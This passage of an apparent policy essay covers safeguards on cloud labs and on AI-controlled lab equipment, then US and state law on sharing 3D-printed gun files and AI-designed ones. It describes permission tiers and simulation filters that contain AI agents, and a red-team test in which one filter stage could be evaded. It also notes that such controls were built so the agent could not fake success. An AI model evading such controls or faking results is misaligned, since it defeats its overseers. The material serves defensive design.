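Brockmann and colleagues also doubt that anyone could make a weapon using a cloud lab alone. A cloud lab might help with development and testing, but an order for a large quantity of a toxic substance would probably attract attention, and other obstacles would remain outside the lab. Drawing partly on another RAND report, they add that customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment well and foresee how it might fail. That need for experience looks like a weaker barrier than it did in May 2025, because GPT-5 supplied much of the experimental planning in Boston, although expert staff were on hand and people had already defined the problem.

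They recommend that governments write guidance for cloud labs and contact the labs directly, since new companies often don't know that export rules apply to them. *Know Your Scientist* (February 2026) proposes a more demanding, three-tier system that borrows from the checks banks use against money laundering. Research institutions vouch for their own scientists, software screens outputs for dangerous biological sequences, and continuous monitoring checks for behaviour that doesn't fit the user's declared purpose. The proposal concerns biological AI tools, but a cloud lab could organise its checks in the same way.

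Vouching for scientists, like checking identities at a broker, does little about an agent that acts on its own. Monitoring might catch such an agent, but it depends on knowing what normal use looks like, and agents are changing that. A customer who suddenly orders thousands of mixtures may just have started using an agent.

A smaller proposal is to review the procedure itself. At a hackathon in April 2026, Gault built a prototype that checks a cloud-lab protocol as a whole, because each step can look ordinary on its own. It traces what happens to each material and reports which rule a protocol has triggered and why. An AI model can comment on the findings but cannot silently overrule them. The prototype is far from something a company could rely on, but cloud labs do receive a written protocol that software can examine, and most workshops never receive one.

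### Limits in the equipment

GPT-5 chose the recipes in Boston, but Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that moved the robots. In more recent experiments, models have written the machine instructions themselves, as Coscientist did, sometimes for equipment that a bad instruction could damage. Owners of such equipment have a reason to build limits into it, and these limits, like a spending cap, work regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

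In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), Penkov, Fu and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write recipes for a sputtering system, which deposits extremely thin layers of material in a vacuum. The goal was a mirror made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. With the calibration data Claude had received, the thickness was off by 20%. After two rounds of measurement and correction, the error was 0.79%, within the 3% limit the researchers had set beforehand.

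Claude reached the machine through a connector with 17 tools, using a digital key that belonged to one of three access tiers. A key for the lowest tier, Read, lets an agent inspect the machine but not upload or start a recipe. The Recipe and Manual tiers each add powers to those of the tier below. Installation-wide ceilings can lower the tier of every key. When a command arrives, the control program checks it again against the key's tier and rejects it before it reaches the hardware if it exceeds that tier. Interlocks block certain actions outright, including for a person at the operator's panel. The owner can also prevent the agent's server from starting.

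All these checks run in the control program, outside the agent, whereas the Agent Fabrication Network only instructs agents not to call one of its tools. Penkov and colleagues also had people enter every measurement used to decide whether a mirror was good enough, and Claude's account could not change those records. Claude could therefore appear successful only by making a good mirror or breaking into the system.

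The researchers did not test whether the limits would withstand deliberate attacks, and do not claim that they would. They found sixteen ways the agent's interface could fail in ordinary use. For example, a reply of "success" meant only that the control program had accepted a command. The program discarded one badly formed command without warning, so the agent treated a power supply as on when it was off. An emergency stop took about 30 seconds to finish, long after the agent had received its reply. An agent has to check the machine's state after each command, or it may base its next decision on wrong information.

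Penkov and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier one at Duke University. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that let Claude write programs for a trapped-ion experiment, which holds charged atoms in place with electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. Every command needs its own digital token, which permits only that exact command. Before issuing a token automatically, a filter runs Claude's program in a simulation and compares every operation with limits for each device. If the program uses a device that has no limits on file, or if the simulation is inconclusive, the filter blocks the program and a person decides. Sensitive operations always need a person's approval.

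Wang and colleagues gave Claude no control over some equipment. The filter rejects any program that operates the oxygen valve. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs on a separate power supply, and Claude has no connection to it. The lack of a connection is about as dependable as a limit can be, provided nobody later adds one for convenience.

The Duke team also attacked its own filter, with 1,932 test programs and about 250 further tests. Penkov and colleagues report that one stage of the filter could be evaded, and that all 631 legitimate programs in a comparison set passed. If those programs were typical, the filter probably blocks fewer than 0.5% of legitimate programs. A check on an order for parts or an experiment is unlikely to do as well, because it is easier to tell whether a voltage exceeds its limit than to judge the purpose of an experiment, which is often open to interpretation.

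*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform for synchrotron beamlines, the stations at a particle accelerator where scientists examine samples with intense X-rays. The platform was being tested at one beamline at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley. People and agents use the same commands, and their login determines which ones work. Staff can also give the agent different tools at different beamlines, so that it doesn't use a capability from one beamline at another where it would be unsafe.

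An outside agent connecting to Lightfall has to give its name and version, and the person using the beamline approves or refuses the connection. If the person doesn't respond quickly, Lightfall refuses it. Once approved, the agent receives that person's credentials for the rest of the session. This is convenient during a long experiment, but it means a single click covers everything the agent does afterwards. Duke's system requires permission far more often, which would exhaust its operators if the simulation couldn't handle most of the requests.

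### Protecting the machine and controlling the product

The sputtering system rejects any command that breaks an interlock, but it has no information about what the layers are for. Penkov and colleagues note that a recipe can pass every check and still produce a poor mirror. Wang and colleagues likewise did not intend their filter to judge whether an experiment is sensible. Both systems protect equipment, but they would do little to stop someone from making something harmful, because a dangerous mixture can stay within every limit on volume and temperature.

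Some limits restrict what a remote laboratory can make. In the Ginkgo experiment, every well received the same DNA, which determined the protein it would produce. GPT-5 could change the salts and sugars, but the result would still be either green fluorescent protein or nothing useful. The team had not chosen this arrangement as a safeguard, but it was a stronger one than any review of individual recipes. A person also had to buy any new ingredients and load them onto the machine.

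Claude-Light is a teaching instrument at Carnegie Mellon University. Each experiment sets the colour of a small lamp and reads a light sensor. *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (Kitchin, 2025) reports that by February 2025 people at more than 1,800 internet addresses had used it for over 73,000 experiments. The instrument can be open to almost anyone, including their agents, because nobody can make anything harmful with it.

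The sputtering laboratory also has a rule about products, which requires a person to authorise any new pair of materials. This rule is less secure than the interlocks that protect the machine, because it is in the written instructions and depends on the operator to apply it.

Commercial cloud labs can't narrow their equipment in the same way, because they sell access to a wide range of it. The US framework on DNA screening defines them partly by their "diversity of analytical and synthesis capabilities". The catalogue of Emerald's materials that Boiko and colleagues gave Coscientist listed 1,110 items. A lab can decide which of its own materials each customer may use, but it has less control over the samples that customers send in, because unless it tests them, it must rely on the customer's description of what they contain.

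## The Liberator pistol files and US export law, 2013 to 2021

A rule against publishing a design file applies before there is an order or a machine to check, and so earlier than any limit in a laboratory's equipment. The US government has been trying to enforce such a rule since May 2013, when the State Department used export law to tell a group called Defense Distributed to take the files for a plastic pistol off the internet. The dispute went through four federal courts in eight years, and the resulting rule is still in force. None of the courts finally decided whether the government can make people ask permission before they publish a gun file, which was the question both sides cared about most.

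### The files and the letter

Defense Distributed is a nonprofit that publishes free information about 3D-printing weapons to promote what it calls "popular access to arms". In late 2012 and early 2013 it posted design files for a trigger guard, two receivers, a rifle magazine and the Liberator, a largely plastic single-shot pistol. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, noted that US citizens could legally make such weapons for their own use, without serial numbers, and that the case would not change this. The State Department therefore had power over arms exports but not over somebody printing a pistol at home in Texas.

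On 8 May 2013 the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses arms exports, wrote that Defense Distributed "may have released" controlled technical data without approval. It told the group to remove the files immediately and apply for a ruling on them. Penalties for violating the export rules included fines of more than a million dollars and, for intentional violations, up to 20 years in prison. Defense Distributed took the files down.

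By then other people had copies. Judge Edith Jones, who dissented from the Fifth Circuit's ruling, put the downloads at "hundreds of thousands", a phrase she quoted without giving its source. Another common figure is more than 100,000 in the first two days. Neither figure measures how many people printed a pistol. The exact number of downloads hardly matters for a recall, because one copy is enough to put the files on a file-sharing site. All the files the group had published were still on sites such as The Pirate Bay in 2016, as both the majority and the dissent agreed.

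### How posting a file became an export

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the president control exports of anything on the US Munitions List. The State Department does this through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 2013 the list covered ordinary firearms as well as military ones, along with "technical data", the information needed to design, make or repair a listed item. Under ITAR, disclosing such data to a foreign person counted as an export, even if that person was in the United States.

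The State Department combined these definitions. The pistol files were potentially technical data about a listed weapon. Posting them on a web page that anyone in the world could open disclosed them to foreigners, which made it an export that needed prior approval, whether or not the publisher wanted foreign readers. A customs officer can stop a crate of rifles leaving the country without affecting rifle sales in Texas, but the department had no similar way to remove a web page only for foreigners. A rule about foreign readers therefore also kept the files from Americans, who were allowed to have them.

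Jones thought the theory stretched the word "export" too far. In ordinary use and in earlier court decisions, exporting means sending goods to another country, usually for trade. ITAR also exempted information in the public domain, such as the contents of bookshops, libraries and open conferences. Foreigners visit all of these, so if a possible foreign reader were enough to make something an export, little of the exemption would be left. The department replied that people need its approval before they put technical data into the public domain. But in nearly forty years of export controls, it had never tried to enforce them against someone for posting files on the internet. In 2015 it proposed adding internet posting to the definition of an export, but had not adopted the change when the Fifth Circuit ruled. The proposal may have been meant only as a clarification, but it casts some doubt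 on the claim that the old definition already covered the case.

Defense Distributed replied mainly that the files were speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that the approval process was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. The government answered that the files were functional because someone who downloads one can make a gun part "at the push of a button", so the rule was aimed at what the file does rather than the ideas in it. Jones disagreed, writing that a design file doesn't operate anything by itself, because somebody has to supply the printer, the materials, more software and some know-how. She thought such a file differed from a blueprint only in degree.

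Making a part takes less human work than it did in 2016, because an AI agent can now choose a process, prepare a file and start a printer. That strengthens the government's argument that files are functional, but it also makes the argument harder to limit to files. Once a model can turn a written description into a part, the description is functional too, and a licence requirement for descriptions would cover many books.

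The approval process was also slow. The regulations let applicants ask for faster treatment if they had no answer after 45 days, yet Defense Distributed waited nearly two years. According to Lawfare, the department decided that six of the files originally posted fell under ITAR, along with several new ones. It cleared some others. It never restricted exports of the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that the group sold, or of the machine's manual.

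### The Texas case

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the approval requirement during the case. The government argued that people could adapt the files to make guns that metal detectors would probably miss, and that such guns could be used in assassinations or to attack aircraft abroad. It also argued that countries under arms embargoes, guerrillas and terrorists could use the files to make spare parts. An embargo on shipping weapons would achieve less if anyone could download them.

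The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2015), refused the injunction. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one, leaving the restriction in place. The majority reasoned that if the court wrongly kept the restriction, the publishers would lose some of their rights temporarily. If it wrongly lifted the restriction, the harm would be permanent, because the publishers would post new files, other people would copy them, and no later judgment could get them back.

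The publishers had called this absurd, because anyone could already get the files from The Pirate Bay. The majority replied that the case also concerned files the group had not yet released, including those for milling the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle, the part that US law treats as the firearm. Both sides relied on the fact that nobody can recall a published file, which the publishers thought made the rule pointless and the majority thought made it urgent. I think these positions conflict less than they seem to, because a restriction can be nearly useless for files already published and still useful for those that aren't.

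The majority's argument assumes that if one publisher withholds a file, the public won't soon get an equivalent from another source. Jones pointed out that designs for six-shot and eight-shot handguns, printable largely in plastic, had already appeared online. The majority answered that the ability to make untraceable guns "with virtually no technical skill" was not yet widespread. That was fair in 2016, when printing a working gun still took some skill, but it made the case for the restriction depend on how good the technology was. The majority also called the loss of speech temporary, although the group had already gone more than three years without permission to publish.

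The Fifth Circuit expressly left open whether the files were protected speech, how strictly courts should review the rule, whether posting was an export, and whether ITAR imposed an unlawful prior restraint. The full court declined to rehear the case in 2017, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in 2018.

### The settlement and the states

The government had won at every stage of the case. In April 2018 it was still telling the Texas court that printed weapons posed "unique threats to world peace", according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), but it settled later that month. The State Department agreed to propose a rule removing the files from the Munitions List, to suspend the restriction in the meantime, and to send Defense Distributed a letter approving the files for unlimited distribution.

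The State Department published the proposed rule on 24 May 2018 without mentioning 3D-printed guns. The public could comment until 9 July, and the settlement became public on 10 July. On 27 July the department issued the letter and temporarily changed the US Munitions List. Defense Distributed then briefly had written permission to publish its gun files online, which the government had spent five years preventing.

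Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle. They relied on administrative law, which requires an agency to follow certain procedures and give adequate reasons when it changes its policy, and did not ask the court to decide whether gun files are speech. The court blocked the temporary change in 2018, partly because guns with no identifying marks are difficult to trace and because courthouses and prisons would bear the cost of looking for guns that a metal detector might miss. In November 2019 it ruled that the change was unlawful. The department had considered whether controlling small firearms gave the United States a military or intelligence advantage, but not world peace, national security and foreign policy, which Congress had also told it to consider. It had also failed to explain what was wrong with its own earlier findings about the danger.

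The court ruled only that the department had abandoned the restriction in the wrong way, which a government can usually fix by redoing the paperwork. It did not decide whether the original restriction was constitutional. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, dismissed the appeals as moot in July 2020, according to Justia's docket for *State of Washington, et al v. Second Amendment Foundation, et al* (2020). By then the government had issued a permanent rule.

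### The move to the Commerce Department

The final rule, published on 23 January 2020, moved most non-military firearms and their technical data from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce generally doesn't control information that has been published, including on the open internet. Without a special provision, the move would have ended export controls on gun files once someone posted them online.

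Commerce had accepted that in the proposed rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Commerce, explains in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) why the department changed its mind. Many people had written in about untraceable guns, and the bureau agreed that worldwide access to the files could undercut efforts against arms trafficking. It therefore added an exception, section 734.7(c) of its regulations, to its definition of "published". Under the exception, a file posted on the internet stays under control if it is in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a CNC machine or similar equipment that can use it to produce a complete firearm or its frame or receiver.

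The exception is much narrower than the State Department's theory. It doesn't apply to books or magazines, discussion of how guns work, or files for most other parts. The bureau answered the First Amendment objection by pointing to this narrowness and arguing that a ready-to-use file causes a machine to make something. It singled out the internet because the harm it had identified came from easy, untraceable distribution. Whatever the merits of the constitutional argument, this rule is better designed than the one in the 2013 letter because it specifies the bureau's concern, and an amateur gunsmith with a blog can tell that it doesn't apply to most of what they post.

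Critics thought the rule for gun files was too narrow. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, quotes the states' argument that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" the files. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued on the day the rules came out. On 6 March 2020, three days before the rules were due to take effect, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ordered the State Department to keep the files on its own list but let the rest of the transfer go ahead (*State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, 2020). It found that the states would probably be able to show that the government had not given proper notice of a special rule for gun files. It also noted evidence that someone with "virtually no expertise" could print a gun even from a file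 that a printer couldn't initially read, which cast doubt on a rule limited to ready-to-use files.

The Ninth Circuit threw out that order by two votes to one in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). Congress had barred courts from reviewing the "designation" of items for the Munitions List, and the majority read that word to include removing items. Congress had also exempted Commerce's export rules from the usual kind of lawsuit. Because the states could not win on either point, the majority did not consider whether the government's reasons were good. It also did not decide whether the files were dangerous or whether publishing them was protected speech.

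Dissenting, Judge Robert Whaley thought the word "designation" was ambiguous enough to allow review, and he was plainly angry about the settlement. The government had received around 3,000 comments before the deadline, only a small fraction of them about gun files, and then more than 106,000 emails after the settlement became public. Whaley questioned the State Department's candour and noted that it had never explained why it settled a case it was winning.

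The Second Amendment Foundation complained that the states had left it and Defense Distributed out of the suit to avoid a First Amendment argument, which it said it would have won. It may be right about the states' motive, but no court had tested its claim that it would have won. Export control of the files finally passed to the Commerce Department on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

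### Whether the restriction worked

As a way to stop people from getting the Liberator files, the restriction failed almost immediately. Copies remained on other sites after the group removed its own, throughout the Texas case, and when the government briefly approved publication in 2018. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General described the files as widely available online in 2013, the year that federal firearms agents tested the pistol.

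The effect on the publisher was much stronger. Defense Distributed removed its files, applied for rulings and, up to the Fifth Circuit's decision in 2016, posted no new ones without approval. From 2015 it challenged the approval requirement in court instead of ignoring it. The group had been founded to put gun designs on the internet, but it held back its new ones because the government could find it and its members could go to prison. The people who copied its old files to The Pirate Bay had much less to fear, and they kept the files available.

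Other designers may also have seen what happened and kept their work to themselves. Nobody can count files that were never posted, so the wide availability of gun files shows that the rule didn't make them scarce, but not that it had no effect. The new handgun designs that Jones mentioned suggest that plenty of people carried on, and that a better printed gun didn't depend on the designs Defense Distributed held back.

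The restriction's most plausible success was delay, and I think it deserves some credit for that. The Liberator fired one shot, and other guns were easy to buy, at least in the United States. Printed guns have improved and become cheaper since then, according to the inspector general, so an uncontrolled file was less dangerous in 2013 than it would be later. Holding back better designs in those years could have given governments time to prepare other controls. But the delay was useful only to the extent that the government used it. The State Department tried to lift the restriction during that time, and the Justice Department did not propose its new definition of a frame or receiver, which also clarified when a kit of parts counts as a firearm, until May 2021, eight years after the letter.

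The delay ends for a person or an AI agent looking for an existing design once one copy is public. An agent can keep searching for that copy longer than most people would.

### The federal rule in 2026

The exception for gun files was still in *§ 734.7 Published* on 13 August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. An amendment in April 2024 widened the exception from one export category to four but did not change the basic test. Anyone who wants to post a ready-to-use file for a firearm, frame or receiver on the open internet first needs a licence from the Commerce Department.

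*FAQs Commerce Category I III Firearms Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021) announces a policy of denying licence applications, because a worldwide posting also reaches embargoed countries and people under sanctions. The only exception is for a publisher who actually knows that everyone who downloads the file is in the United States or Canada and is a national of one of them. Asking visitors to tick a box is not enough. Violators risk up to 20 years in prison and a fine of a million dollars per violation.

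The bureau also addressed the states' concern about files that aren't yet in a form a machine can run. The rule covers any file, including a CAD file, that software can convert into working machine instructions with little or no further input from the operator. But how much input a file needs depends on the software, which keeps improving, so a file could fall outside the rule one year and inside it the next even if no one changes the file.

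Old files remain controlled however many times people have downloaded them, and anyone who wants to repost one needs a separate licence. The bureau took a different approach to bayonets in the same guidance, dropping its specific control on the technology for making them because that technology is so widely known that licensing was "unlikely to be effective". A licence is no better at limiting the spread of a gun file that has been on The Pirate Bay since 2013. The bureau could reasonably say that gun files are more worrying because a ready-to-use file replaces skill in a way that knowledge about bayonets doesn't.

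Within the United States, the rule doesn't restrict making or owning a printed gun, which other laws cover. It also doesn't apply to someone whose AI agent designs a receiver and prints it at home, because that person hasn't posted the files. Americans can give each other the files by hand or by mail as long as no foreign national receives them, although some states have passed stricter laws.

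## State and national bans on sharing or holding gun files

In 2018, New Jersey banned most sharing of gun files with its residents, and California and Washington have since passed their own laws. New York included rules on gun files in its 2026 budget law, which also regulates printers. The State Department was mainly worried about foreigners, while the states want to stop residents from getting untraceable guns without a background check. Unlike the federal government, New Jersey, California and Washington also forbid most people from printing guns, so they can treat sharing a file as helping with a crime.

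### New Jersey's ban on distribution

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed, the publisher of the Liberator files, to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents by 1 August. The group took its files off the web, but until November it sold them through its site and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

That November the legislature passed a criminal law that covers the post as well. The law, as quoted by Krause (2026) in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, bans distributing, "by any means, including the Internet", a digital model that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a firearm, receiver, magazine or firearm component. The ban applies when the recipient is in New Jersey and is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. It covers more kinds of parts than the federal rule, and it explicitly covers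 CAD files, whether or not they are ready for a machine. But it doesn't forbid having a file. A resident who downloaded the Liberator in 2013 can keep it, as long as they don't print it or pass it on to another unlicensed person in the state.

Defense Distributed began publishing online again in 2020. It now screens visitors, and refuses anyone abroad and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. So the ban made a Texas company run a service-level control that it considers unconstitutional. Someone in Pennsylvania who emails the same file to a friend in New Jersey also breaks the law, but is much harder to find.

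### When a gun file is speech

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued in Texas in July 2018. A Texas judge sent the case to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit decided in 2022 that the transfer was a mistake, but it no longer had the power to take the case back, and the New Jersey court declined to return it. In 2023 the New Jersey court dismissed the case and invited the plaintiffs to add facts about their files, but they chose not to. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal.

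The plaintiffs had argued that all computer code is speech. Their best precedent was a 2000 decision by another appeals court, which compared code to a musical score that most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Judge Krause, writing for the Third Circuit, thought the comparison failed because playing music is always expressive, while code can simply make a machine do something. She borrowed a law professor's example that nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank, even if doing so would be an instructive way to teach bank robbery.

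Under the court's test, anyone claiming First Amendment protection for code must show that the restricted use of it communicates ideas. Judges consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it conveys. Purely functional code gets no protection. A court may still uphold a restriction on expressive code if it finds the restriction justified. In 2001, for example, a different appeals court treated software for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld the ban on it.

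The Third Circuit never applied its test to a gun file, because the complaint didn't explain what the files contained or how people used them. Some were plain-text notes about firearms law, which the New Jersey ban doesn't cover. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling. The Second Amendment Foundation complains in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on "legal technicalities". That is more accurate, but the plaintiffs had turned down the chance to fix the complaint, and the new test will make similar cases harder to win.

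Two other parts of the ruling help the state. The plaintiffs argued that the phrase "may be used" was too vague, since a file useful to one programmer may be useless to another. The court answered that the test is what the file can do, a question of fact that a jury can decide. It also rejected the Second Amendment claim, because nobody had said the law stopped them from printing a gun.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the justices requested a response and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners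 v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will take the case, and the ban remains in force.

### California's suit against the publishers

California relies mostly on civil law. Since 2023 it has allowed government lawyers to sue people who knowingly distribute gun-making code to anyone in the state other than licensed manufacturers, police, forensic laboratories and on-duty members of the military. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1263* (2025), distributors are also strictly liable for injuries and damage caused by guns made with their code, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

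The California Department of Justice's *New and Amended Firearms/Weapons Laws* (2026) lists amendments passed in 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026. People harmed by a violation can now bring their own lawsuits. The definition of code now includes code for making barrels and devices that turn a gun into a machine gun. If a website offers such code and encourages people to make guns with it, the law presumes that its owners and managers have broken the distribution rule unless they prove otherwise. It is also now a crime to knowingly or wilfully help someone manufacture a gun unlawfully.

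On 6 February 2026, California and the city of San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation, CTRLPew LLC and three men who run them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the Florida defendants of offering more than 150 designs for guns and illegal accessories to anyone with an internet connection. Investigators used one of the files to make a working handgun in about a business day. The state wants an injunction and $25,000 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted 150 designs as one violation each, every defendant would owe $3.75 million under the distribution rule alone.

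The complaint also shows that the 2023 law had done little to stop these publishers. A state analyst downloaded more than 200 files in June 2024, returned for new designs in March 2025, and downloaded more than 240 files on 7 January 2026, six days after the amendments took effect. The download pages did not block Californians or request a licence. Defense Distributed had screened out New Jersey residents, but Gatalog, according to the complaint, screened nobody. Part of the difference may be that New Jersey threatened criminal punishment while California mostly threatened lawsuits, but the two publishers may also differ in how much risk they will accept.

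The publishers kept their files on an outside video and file-sharing platform and linked to it from their own websites. California did not sue the platform, perhaps because federal law generally protects websites from liability for what users post. If the state wins, a court can order the publishers to remove their files, but copies will probably survive, as copies of the Liberator's files did. The publishers had planned for this, and the complaint quotes them as wanting their final, tested files to "live forever", so that a complete stranger could find and use them.

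CTRLPew responded within days by suing in federal court in Florida, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). CTRLPew's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) names California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney. The gun-rights site Bearing Arms reports in *CTRLPEW Goes After California for Attacking His Rights* (2026) that the plaintiffs describe their files as digital sculptures full of satire, including a design that mocks the governor of Pennsylvania. They also say that a printer can't run the files until other software converts them.

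The New Jersey case lacked facts like these, although a Florida court doesn't have to follow the Third Circuit. The argument has a weakness even under that court's test. A joke in a gun part's shape or name may be expressive, but California objects to the file because it can produce a working part, and the publishers tested their files to make sure they produced working parts.

### Washington's law on holding files

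Washington went further than New Jersey and California by making it an offence to hold a file with certain intentions. The Washington Governor's Office's *Bill Actions* (2026) records that the governor signed the law on 24 March 2026, and nearly all of it took effect immediately.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (2026) covers code for CNC milling machines as well as 3D printers. It bans selling, transferring or distributing code for a firearm, or for an unfinished frame or receiver, except to federally licensed manufacturers and to dealers licensed only for repairs. Nobody else may possess such code with intent to make the item on a printer or milling machine. Possessing it with intent to give it to an unlicensed person is also an offence.

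The law as passed lets a journalist or collector keep a gun file, provided they don't intend to make the gun or pass the file to an unlicensed person. It is narrower than the ban described by NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which told its members that the bill prohibits private individuals from possessing such files. Prosecutors have to prove what the owner intended, which is hard if they find only the file and much easier if they also find a half-printed receiver.

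A first violation carries a $500 penalty, the second is a misdemeanour, and later ones are gross misdemeanours. Washington applies the same scale to anyone who makes a single untraceable gun. Penalties are harsher for anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps someone barred from having guns to make an untraceable or undetectable one, including by sending the code. The first offence is a gross misdemeanour, and knowingly repeating it is a felony.

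| Law | Forbidden act | Required intent | Penalty | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2018 | Distributing a gun file to someone in the state | None stated in the provision | Criminal | Recipients who are registered or licensed manufacturers |
| California, distribution rule | Distributing gun code to someone in the state | Knowledge | Up to $25,000 per violation, damages, injunction | Recipients who are licensed manufacturers, on-duty military, police or forensic laboratories |
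| California, 2025 offence | Causing or helping someone to make a gun unlawfully | Knowledge or wilfulness | Misdemeanour | Lawful manufacture |
| Washington, sharing | Selling, transferring or distributing code for a firearm or unfinished frame or receiver | None stated in the provision | $500, then criminal penalties for repeat violations | Recipients who are federally licensed manufacturers or repair-only dealers |
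| Washington, holding | Possessing such code | Intent to make the item, or to give the code to an unlicensed person | Same as for sharing | Same licence holders |

### Fewer files or fewer guns

A successful prosecution or lawsuit would prove that a state can enforce its file law, but it is much harder to show that the law led people to make fewer guns. Most of the cases that California's complaint cites as examples of the danger began with guns. In one, a San Francisco man received six years in prison for selling ghost guns from his home, where police also found two printers and a milling machine. In another, police investigating a triple shooting in San Jose found a loaded printed handgun at the suspect's home. A file may have played a part in each case, but police had other ways to discover the crime and could bring charges under other laws.

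The statistics don't isolate the effect of file laws either. Los Angeles police recovered 1,921 ghost guns in 2021 and 790 in 2024. California's attorney general credits the state's 2022 and 2023 reforms with a substantial effect, and he may be right, but those reforms also restricted the unfinished frames and receivers that people had typically used to make ghost guns. The file rule was one of several changes and came towards the end of the period.

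California averaged more than 11,000 recoveries a year from 2021 to 2025, but the statewide figures are less useful here because from 2024 they include conversion devices as well as ghost guns. San Francisco's police recovered hundreds of ghost guns between 2022 and 2025, about 40 of which had printed parts. A law against sharing or holding gun files could affect guns like those 40 and any made on milling machines, but it would do little about guns made from kits.

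The complaint also says that printed guns became more attractive after federal rules tightened on kits. If so, printed guns could become more common even while a file law was slowing their spread. A useful study would count printed guns separately, identify the design of each one, and compare states with and without file laws over several years. The comparison would probably still understate any effect the laws have, because people carry guns and send files across state lines.

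### Designs that nobody has published

Every file in these lawsuits had a publisher. An AI model that can design mechanical parts might produce a file for a new gun part, so the user would not need to download a published one.

The New Jersey and Washington laws seem to cover a gun file designed by an AI model. Both apply to digital models that may be used to program a machine to make a listed item, regardless of who designed them or whether anyone has seen them before. The Third Circuit's reading depends on what a file can do, so a file for a part that an AI model has just designed is in the same position as the Liberator's. A description in ordinary words would probably fall outside both laws, even if a capable AI model could turn it into a part.

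It is less clear who has broken the law if a company's chatbot designs a receiver and sends the file to an unlicensed user in New Jersey. A court could decide that the company distributed the file, since the law covers distribution "by any means". In California, the company could argue that it did not knowingly distribute anything, because no employee knew what the model had produced. The state could then sue under another rule from the 2025 amendments, which covers people who recklessly facilitate unlawful gunmaking. That claim would be strong against a company that advertised a gun-designing chatbot, but weaker against one that had trained its model to refuse.

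In a letter supporting the amendments, which the Senate committee quotes, California's attorney general warned that some companies had announced plans for chatbots that would guide users through making a ghost gun and generate the code on demand. The version of the bill that the committee analysed applied the presumption against website operators to any "electronic portal, database, or platform", which is broad enough to include a chatbot. For the presumption to apply, the operator would still have to encourage people to make guns or share the code, and a general-purpose assistant normally doesn't.

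If the model generates the file on the user's own computer, nobody has distributed it, so New Jersey's law applies only when the user prints the part or passes on the file. Washington's law applies earlier, as soon as someone holds the file and intends to make the gun, so it is the best suited of the three to privately generated designs.

The First Amendment would probably be a smaller obstacle here than in the Florida case. When a model writes instructions and sends them straight to a printer, no person reads them, and it is unclear what ideas they communicate or to whom. But enforcement would be much harder. California built its case by downloading files from a public website. A privately generated file has no web page or known publisher, and investigators have no earlier copy to compare it with. Police would most likely find it while searching a computer for some other reason, perhaps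 because they had already found the gun.

These laws apply less well to an agent acting on its own. Washington's possession offence requires a person who intends to make or share the item, but an operator may not know that the agent has designed a receiver. California's distribution rule also depends on what a person knew. Until the operator finds the file, there may be nobody either state could punish.

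## Print services, machine shops and kit sellers as gatekeepers

A law against sharing gun files does little about a design that nobody has published. But if the designer sends the file to a print service or machine shop, the company can see the shape and refuse the job. Companies that sell printers, milling machines and gun kits can also refuse customers, and so can the carriers that deliver the goods. Some American companies have done this voluntarily. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, has required others to check their customers.

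### Refusals without a law

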